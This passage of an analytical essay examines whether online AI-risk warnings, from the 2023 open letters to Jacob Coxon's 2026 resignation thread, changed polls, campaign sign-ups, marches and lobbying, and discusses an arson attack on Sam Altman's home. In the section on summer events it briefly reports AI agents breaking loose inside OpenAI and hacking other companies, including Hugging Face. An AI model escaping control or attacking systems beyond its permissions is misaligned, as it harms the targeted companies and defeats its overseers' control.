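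Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, reports similar reasons. Two-thirds don't trust AI to be safe, mainly because of inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Only the last reason comes close to the argument for AGI risk, and someone could want stricter regulation of chatbots without having heard that argument.

Many people also have no settled view. When Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, a third said they weren't sure, and Yam compared them to undecided voters. Others hold views that would surprise specialists. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* notes that respondents in Seismic's five countries expected AI's greatest benefits to be in biosecurity and preventing pandemics, whereas many people who work on AI safety fear that AI will help someone start a pandemic.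 The public may be right, since AI could also speed up vaccine research, but this answer suggests that warnings about engineered viruses haven't reached most people.

### Where people hear about AI

A notable share of respondents to Pew's open question mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks films like these prepared the public to fear AI in a way that nothing prepared it to fear smartphones. Both films are decades older than any AI safety channel, so some of the fear creators encounter in their audiences predates their work. But naming a film doesn't prove it caused the fear. Jacob Coxon compared AI development to *Terminator* after working at Anthropic, and a viewer might likewise use the film as shorthand for something they learned on YouTube.

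In a 2024 Pew survey, 21% of American adults and 37% of those under 30 said they regularly got news from influencers on social media. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 54% of Americans had used social media or video platforms for news in the previous week, compared with 50% for television. These figures cover news in general. Someone who follows a creator for election news may never have seen a video about AGI, and someone who watches AI in Context may not think of it as news.

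Pollsters would have to ask about specific videos to trace concern about AGI to creators. They should ask how worried people are before mentioning any creators, because the names might remind respondents of what to fear. They should also include a few videos that don't exist. If 5% of people said they recognised a real video and 3% said they recognised an invented one, as many as three-fifths of those who claimed to recognise the real video could be mistaken. Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking volunteers to share their YouTube viewing history, though people who agree to that may not be typical.

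A harder problem is that a poll may include too few viewers of a given video to measure their views precisely. If 2% of adults have watched the video, a poll of 1,000 people will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 22 percentage points. A pollster would need to question 20,000 people to find about 400 viewers and reduce the margin to about five points.

To allow for self-selection, the pollster would also have to question the same people at least twice and see whether those who watched a video in between became more worried than similar people who didn't. The survey should also ask about conversations, because otherwise a man whose daughter watches Species and tells him about it would count as someone the channel never reached.

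## Public attention and opinion before and after major online warnings

A few warnings about AI have spread so widely that a national poll might detect their effect. Researchers can treat such a warning as a natural experiment and compare answers to the same question shortly before and after it. Other events in the same weeks could also explain a change, because researchers neither chose the date nor kept a comparison group away from the news. The comparison also requires two polls with matching wording, which are not available for most of the big warnings of 2023 to 2026.

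### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Between the two, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked that May.

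OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the first letter, so Pew's annual surveys can't separate their effects. YouGov's question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" gives a closer comparison. In a poll taken between the March letter and the May statement, 18% of Americans were very concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives results for 1,989 adults on 20 November. If the results are listed in the usual order, from "very concerned" down to "not sure", 18% were again very concerned and another 25% were somewhat concerned.

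The widely publicized May statement had no visible effect on the share of people who were very worried six months later. It may have raised that share for a few weeks or stopped it from falling. The two polls can't be used to test the effect of the March letter because both were taken after it.

A year later, in the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 36% were very or somewhat concerned about extinction, down from 43%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Concern fell even though well-placed people were still warning the public. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left after disputes over safety, and Jan Leike resigned with a post, viewed 6.1 million times, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

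### A book and a documentary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. A year later, they and a colleague looked back on it in a LessWrong post of the same name (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). They report that the book was an instant bestseller, drew praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and reached the floor of Congress in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy. This is good evidence that prominent people noticed the book. But a nonfiction book can become a bestseller by selling several thousand copies in a week, so most Americans who encountered its argument probably did so through an interview or a video.

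Concern was already rising before the book appeared, so the book alone is unlikely to explain the increase since 2024. In mid-2025, YouGov found that the share of people worried about AI ending the human race had gone up since March of that year. By April 2026, it was 45%.

The poll taken soonest after the book's publication has no earlier equivalent to compare it with. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. If Yahoo had also asked these questions in August, the comparison would have been a reasonable test of the book's effect on public opinion.

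The documentary *The AI Doc*, which interviews both people who fear AI and people who welcome it, reached cinemas in the spring of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults its core questions about AI between 17 February and 20 March, and asked another 1,320 the same questions in June and July. With samples of that size, a change of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. If the film changed the mind of one viewer in five, around 50 million American adults would have had to see it for the polls to detect the change.

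### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X on 10 February 2026 about AI's effect on work rather than the risk of extinction. He warned that AI would disrupt and eventually automate almost all knowledge work, and cited Dario Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level knowledge-work jobs would disappear. Kahn (2026) reported in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that the essay had more than 55 million views within about a day, and argued that Shumer's assumptions were flawed.

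Others doubted Shumer's motive for writing the essay. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes a dispute over whether it was an honest warning or "AI-generated word salad" written to sell something. Nahman's *The "world" according to AI pushers* reports that the essay had 80 million views on X alone. Nahman felt her chest tighten as she read it, before she learned that Shumer had a record of exaggerating what his own models could do.

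If reading it affected many people as it affected Nahman, a poll that week should have shown some change. Between 13 and 16 February, in its regular poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how AI would affect the number of jobs. 63% expected fewer jobs, 7% expected more and 12% expected no effect, which was not a significant change since September 2025. A rise of two or three points in the share expecting fewer jobs could have gone unnoticed, but a large rise would have been visible unless that share had first fallen over the winter.

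Less well-timed polls can give a misleading picture of a post's effect. Quinnipiac University Poll found a 14-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs between April 2025 and March 2026, and its second survey took place about five weeks after Shumer's post. Someone who saw only those two surveys might have credited him with part of the rise. YouGov's steady figures suggest that most of it had happened by September 2025, although the two pollsters asked different questions and opinion could also have moved after mid-February.

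Most of Shumer's readers may have already agreed with him about jobs, leaving few to persuade. Nearly two-thirds of Americans already held his view, and those who didn't may have been the least likely to share or finish a long essay about it.

### Coxon's thread and how it spread

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought that it had become more feasible for American laboratories to agree to slow down, but that preventing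 a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

More than half of the first post's views came on the first day, and almost none after the fourth. It had over 90 million views in less than a day, according to a *TIME* interview reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. The count passed 150 million on 10 September, when Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had left the public with no idea what to do. Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (2026) showed 167 million views on 12 September, and Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) showed 169 million three days later.

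X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it or have seen it before. Coxon's post received about one like for every 214 views. View counts can still be used to compare similar posts, and Coxon's had 28 times as many views as Leike's. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had received about one million views.

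Press coverage came before the thread spread among ordinary users. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) calls this an apparently coordinated effort. Paddo responds that anyone leaving a job with a message arranges an embargo with a newspaper. Both can be right. Planning explains the first 15 minutes, but advocates have planned many other launches, and none reached the thread's 169 million views.

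Within about eight hours, Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was over 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

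Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, went further on timing and saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hubinger and Christiano were harder to dismiss than Coxon, who was a junior employee. The political scientist Ian Bremmer dismissed Coxon on those grounds, writing that he was surprised by such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job".

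By Wednesday 9 September Coxon was giving interviews. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he told Axios he had left too early for his Anthropic shares to vest, so he could not profit if the attention raised the company's value. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the story, and newsletter writers and bloggers argued over it for the rest of the week. Independent creators thus mostly amplified and interpreted a warning that came from inside a company and had a newspaper's backing from the start.

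Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, though paddo points out that Sanders had begun drafting it before the thread. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

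Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the leading companies to slow down together, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he accepted Coxon's description of the danger without accepting the ban.

### Why this warning travelled further than others

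Paddo attributes the thread's reach to the colleagues, because the story was no longer one person's claim once Hubinger and others had confirmed it. The timing fits this explanation, since most of the views came after Hubinger's reply. But senior researchers may instead have spoken up because the thread had already spread widely and journalists were asking them about it.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to the state of public opinion. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. Polls first found that a majority opposed them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates. Governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry had moved to restrict it. On this view, Coxon was speaking to people who were already angry with AI companies for other reasons.

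Events in February suggest that public mood alone is not enough of an explanation. Sharma's resignation and Shumer's essay appeared on the same platform in the same month, when the public was turning against data centres, but Shumer's essay got about 80 times as many views. Shumer wrote about his readers' own jobs, whereas Sharma's warning was vaguer and nobody of Hubinger's standing publicly attached a number to it.

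Lichtenberg's third explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and a small accident, such as which account shares a post first, may start it. So the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. If a cascade caused any new concern, that concern should weaken once people stop hearing the claim every day.

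### The polls of mid-September

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after the thread:

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Result | Earlier reading to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, conducted by Public First | Fieldwork 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | None reported |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | On jobs, from May 2026 |
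| The Economist, conducted by YouGov | Fieldwork 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | YouGov reports that concern is "rising quickly" |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | On harm in daily life, from March 2026 |
| AP-NORC | September, published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | None reported |

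The widely repeated 63% figure comes from the first of these. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared the day Politico released its results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the figure. Of 2,064 adults surveyed online, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one.

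"Fear" is therefore the headline writer's word. Someone who sees a moderate risk of disaster may or may not be afraid of it. Landymore (2026) uses an even stronger word in the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although he also reports that 22% thought the risk very small or absent. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

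Comparing this poll's 63% with three other poll results would not show a trend, because all four figures come from different questions. Such comparisons would suggest a ten-point rise from the 53% who told Yahoo and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, a much larger rise from the 27% of voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, and no change from the 63% who said in October 2025 that they expected AI to escape control.

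In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Majorities of both candidates' voters saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's, even though Trump had played the danger down.

The polls appear to conflict on what people wanted done. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Politico's poll had no option to slow down, so people who wanted that would have had to choose between pausing and continuing.

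### Which comparisons survive

The Quinnipiac University Poll provides the most useful baseline because it asked the same question in the same way before and after the thread. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after warnings from Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei and a summer of bad news about AI, 53% did. Given the sample sizes, a real increase of more than a few points is unlikely.

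The Quinnipiac result counts against the idea that the events of September turned people against AI in general, but it does not rule out greater fear of extinction. A person can become more afraid of superintelligence and still expect AI to be useful at work. YouGov's finding that concern was rising quickly may reflect this, since YouGov asked about the seriousness of AI's risks rather than AI's effect on respondents' own lives.

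Public concern about the pace of AI also predates Coxon's thread. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. In September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was too fast and 27% about right (Labow, 2026). The lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, because the polls used different samples and more people chose "too slow" in AP-NORC's. Reporting the September figure as a reaction to the thread would be misleading, since most Americans already held this opinion in the spring.

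YouGov's question about the end of the human race would best test the thread's effect, because the 45% recorded in April is a recent baseline. If a late September reading were much higher, with increases among both conservatives and liberals, something in the intervening months would have changed people's minds about extinction itself. A rise among liberals alone would fit the political split that had opened by 2026 and would be weaker evidence of Coxon's influence.

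### Hacking, share offerings, jobs and an election

Even a clear rise between April and late September could have several causes. The strongest alternative explanation to the thread is what AI systems had done over the summer. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July, OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and outside investigators found in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. More details about the attack on Hugging Face came out on 16 September, the day Politico published its poll.

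These incidents and the thread are not entirely separate causes. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", and most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of it a month earlier. Many people may have learned of the attack from his thread or the coverage of it. A pollster could have measured this by asking respondents in August and again in September whether they had heard of the attack. If awareness jumped after the 8th, the thread mattered, even if the attack itself frightened people.

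Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that talk of extinction had returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public and AI products were rapidly becoming popular. Both the share offerings and the products would have brought AI to the attention of people who had never heard of Coxon. They could also have made some readers more suspicious of the warnings, which may be why a quarter of Politico's respondents saw them as marketing.

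Fears about jobs had been growing for longer. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as they had throughout the previous year. People worried about unemployment may answer every question about AI more pessimistically, including one about extinction. CBS's September poll covered both subjects, so researchers could use its raw data to check whether the people most worried about their work were also the most likely to expect AI to turn on humans.

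Finally, the thread appeared eight weeks before the midterm elections. Data centres were an issue in major races, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Associated Press reported in October. Elections give politicians a reason to comment on whatever people are discussing, which would have kept the story in the news longer. They also encourage survey respondents to answer along party lines, but this effect was probably modest because few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

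These causes overlap too much to estimate the thread's effect from national polls, but the experiments described earlier suggest a plausible size. The Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos raised people's estimates of the risk by about seven points. If reading the thread or a report about it did the same for half of American adults, the national average would have risen by 3.5 points. If the effect then faded as quickly as the chatbots' persuasion did in the British study, between 1.3 and 1.5 points would have remained in October, too little for a poll of 1,000 people to detect.

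### Whether it lasted

Judging by its view count, attention to the thread ended within a week, but the subject held attention for longer. A month after the thread, SmarterArticles asked why people who read the warning had gone back to their chatbots, "quite possibly within the hour". On 23 November, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay about the difference between AI safety and AI doom. However, this commentary may not reflect wider public attention, because commentators write about a subject for as long as editors and subscribers want it, and many of their readers will have followed the argument for years.

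It is harder to establish whether the public was still as concerned by then. The October polls mostly measured how AI ranked as an election issue, and a voter can stop ranking AI as a priority without fearing it any less. The nearest precedent is the aftermath of 2023, when concern about extinction held steady for six months and then fell by about seven points over the following year. If concern followed the same course this time, a poll in December 2026 would show little decline, and autumn 2027 would be a better time to look for one.

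## What audiences did after hearing the warnings

Telling a pollster that you are worried about extinction takes almost no effort. Writing to a lawmaker takes a few minutes, joining a march takes an afternoon and changing careers takes years, so people who do these things are more likely to be sincerely worried. But few people do them, and records of these actions rarely include what those people had watched or read beforehand.

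### Messages to lawmakers

ControlAI counts more than 160,000 messages sent to American and British lawmakers through its online tools between December 2024 and January 2026. More than 30,000 people, or roughly one adult in 10,000 across the two countries, sent about five messages each on average. An American who wrote twice to both senators and their representative would have sent six, so the number of people is a better measure of support than the number of messages.

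The Siliconversations video that asked viewers to use ControlAI's tool accounted for more than 2,000 of the emails sent through it. ControlAI's totals don't show how many of the rest were prompted by other creators, and many could have come from the more than 200,000 subscribers to its own mailing list.

The effect on lawmakers seems to have been small. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026. They estimate that 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's campaign statement did so as a direct result of these emails, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails sent.

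The evaluators state this estimate in one sentence and show no calculation. Their data came from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. They acknowledge their ties to ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The estimate is probably an informed guess by people who saw some of the lawmakers' replies. It is unlikely to be flattery, since a low figure for emails does not help ControlAI, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

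It also covers only direct effects. If 20 letters from constituents persuade a member of Parliament to accept a meeting, and the member signs afterwards, ControlAI would naturally credit the meeting. But a member who signed after receiving emails might have signed anyway.

The evaluators credit most signatures to private briefings. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after being briefed. Even if none of the 160 had backed it beforehand, briefings would account for about 78 signatures and emails for another 5 to 10, leaving around 40 of the 125 unexplained. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting had properly begun. Nobody has published what persuaded them, but colleagues, news reports or a video could have influenced them.

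ControlAI could measure the effect of letters much better. About a quarter of its subscribers are British, or roughly 77 for each of the 650 parliamentary constituencies. It could ask subscribers in a random half of the constituencies to write, wait two months before asking the others, and compare how many MPs in each half signed or agreed to a meeting.

The evaluation also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. That depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. These are the rates for members of the Commons alone:

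| Campaign | Members of the Commons | Time | Members per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |

ControlAI had a harder job than the other campaigns. It started with no parliamentary contacts and an issue that hardly any legislator had spoken about, whereas 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask also asked for less, since most of its signatures were on a parliamentary motion that commits members to very little. But the Big Ask shows that letters can matter when there are enough of them. Around 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and a climate bill was on the government's agenda 18 months after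 the launch. The letters were not the only cause, since more than 100 organisations backed the campaign.

Signing ControlAI's statement also commits a signatory to less than it may appear. The statement says that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not the ban that ControlAI wants. Some signatories have gone further. In March 2026 a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May.

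### Changes of career

A single viewer who becomes a researcher may matter more to AI safety than thousands who send an email. The best-known evidence that videos turn viewers into researchers is thin. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in the field because of Robert Miles's videos. In the main text of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch writes only that a few people have such careers "at least partially due to his videos".

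Three of about 50 people is 6%. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of the field that size would leave the true share anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Abramovitch also asked about video creators, so anyone who entered the field because of a book or a friend had no reason to mention it.

It is also unclear what the three would have done otherwise. A teenager who enjoys long technical videos about AI might have found the subject on LessWrong a year later. People often meet an idea several times before acting on it. Someone could see a Computerphile video at 16, read a forum at 20 and apply for a job at 24 because a friend suggested it. In a survey, that person would name the video when asked where they first heard of AI safety, but the friend when asked what made them apply.

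Surveys of AI safety workers and forum members also leave out people who watched the same videos and went into another profession. They can show how common each route into the field is, but not how often watching a video leads someone into it. An organisation could learn more by asking applicants to a training course what they had watched and then, several years later, comparing those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. This would at least separate the effect of the course from the effect of applicants' existing interest.

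Some people make large sacrifices for the cause without becoming researchers. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. Schmidt explains his worry with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop the broom he enchanted. The poem is more than two centuries old, so even a committed activist's view of the danger need not have come from the internet.

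### Joining and marching

The clearest sign that an online warning moved people to act came in September 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. The group's director, Joseph Miller, was one of two people at its first protest in 2023. He said that membership had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", and attributed the change to Coxon's message. News from the same period about AI agents hacking companies probably contributed.

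Signing up may mean little more than leaving an email address. Far fewer people have marched. In a press release, the organisers of a London march on 28 February counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI (PauseAI, 2026). A later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives the figure as around 300. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), and Sloan (2026), who took part in another march in July, put that crowd in the "low hundreds".

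Protests after Coxon's thread drew far fewer people in San Francisco than in London. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September, nine days after the thread appeared. In London, about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* ("Young people march in London to demand a pause on AI"). Hundreds more turned out for the same cause, or a related one, on 5 December, Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

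| Date in 2026 | City | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
| July | San Francisco | Low hundreds | Sloan |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 21 November | London | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds | Mills |

The September rally was outside a business conference on a Thursday morning, when most people were at work, so its size is a poor measure of public feeling. The two PauseAI marches in London are easier to compare because both were on Saturdays, and turnout roughly tripled in the nine months between them. The December march is weak evidence of fear of AGI, because the environmental group Extinction Rebellion helped to organise it and the marchers also objected to the expansion of data centres.

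Even the largest of these protests was small. If PauseAI UK gained at least 20,000 sign-ups in September, no more than one in 20 of those people marched in November, and the share must be lower because some of the marchers had joined earlier. By comparison, lgonza and the co-author mention London marches of more than 300,000 people over Gaza. When Sloan's march passed a baseball stadium during a game, Sloan thought that most of the fans inside, who were watching the game rather than marching, probably agreed with the protesters more than with the AI companies, and that may well be right.

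Some of the activity is too small to show up in crowd counts. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people who attended a weekend event with European politicians later arranged meetings with their own members of the European Parliament. Legislators may remember such a meeting longer than many identical emails.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026).

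The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes the federal charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, then struck the glass doors of the AI company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. They say officers found him with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning", in which he called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

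He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). It is not certain that the attacker acted alone. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

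The suspect had spent time in online communities concerned with AGI risk. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role and attended no events. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and once wrote "it's time to actually act". Another group, Stop AI, told KRDO that he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a blog in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

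Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said a week later that some of the public conversation about AI was not responsible, and that ideas of this kind "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Lehane criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity, but also mocked optimists who promise everyone a beachside home. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's posts and described "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric", according to NonZero Newsletter.

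Others pointed out that AI companies had spread the same fears. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that executives used warnings of catastrophe to sell their products and are now telling everyone to calm down. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't answer Lehane's point, because if frightening people about extinction can lead to violence, it can do so no matter who does the frightening.

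Safety groups immediately condemned the attack. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI also argued that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. That is plausible, and Stop AI urged restraint in its reply to the suspect's question. But if the charges are true, the suspect spent two years on PauseAI's server and still carried out the attack.

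The document and the posts are good evidence about motive. If he wrote them, he believed that AI threatened humanity, and he must have picked up the argument somewhere. They don't establish whether the warnings caused the attack, which depends on what he would have done without them. A person developing psychosis might have fixated on another subject and target. His posts grew more urgent over time, which could mean that frightening material made him dangerous or that a worsening illness drew him to frightening material.

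A single case cannot show which of these possibilities is true. Suppose one in 40 million people would attack an AI executive without ever hearing an extinction warning, and the warnings raise this to one in 20 million. The warnings would have doubled the danger, yet even someone who knew everything about one attacker could not tell whether he would have attacked anyway. For the same reason, safety groups cannot show that their warnings played no part.

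Anger about other AI issues, such as data centres, may also turn violent. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Gibson said a note reading "No data centers" was under the doormat. Police had not named a suspect or a motive when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered both incidents. A better test of Lehane's claim would be to count threats and attacks against people who work in AI each month and see whether they rose after surges of attention to extinction, such as the one in September.

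### Distress among viewers

Anxiety could harm far more people than violence could. The anxious messages that Kat Tenbarge received after Coxon's thread, and Nahman's reaction to Shumer's essay, show that warnings can upset people. They don't show how many people were upset or for how long, partly because people who feel fine after watching a video have little reason to write to a journalist about it.

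Worry is not always harmful. An advocate could argue that, if the danger is real, a viewer who spends an evening worrying and then writes to a senator has responded sensibly. A warning that leaves someone unable to sleep or study for months is harder to defend. To distinguish brief worry from lasting distress, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a warning or an unrelated film, then give both groups a standard anxiety questionnaire that day and again a month later. They would need a large sample, because the average score could barely change even if a few vulnerable people became much worse.

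### What actions reveal that polls do not

A warning can multiply a movement's membership without measurably changing national polls. In September, tens of thousands of Britons joined a campaign within days, while the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good was no higher than in March. The two countries differ, but both results could have appeared in either one, since even 90,000 people are less than 0.2% of British adults.

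Such sign-ups may also come mostly from people who were already worried. Coxon's thread could have given them a reason to act without changing their beliefs, which is what John Sherman of the AI Risk Network hoped outreach would do. Before-and-after polls about the likelihood of extinction would miss this effect.

Records of action are also incomplete. They miss voters who quietly switch candidates over AI and students who decide against a job at an AI company. Someone who lives far from London or San Francisco may never have had a march to join. Campaign groups also choose which totals to publish, and most of their figures mix newcomers with people who have been involved for years.

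Campaigners could fill one of these gaps with little effort. A creator can put a different link under each video so that a group knows which video brought in each new member, and the sign-up form can ask how worried the person was a month ago. PauseAI UK could still ask the people who joined in September how worried they were before the thread, although their memories of this will be getting less reliable.
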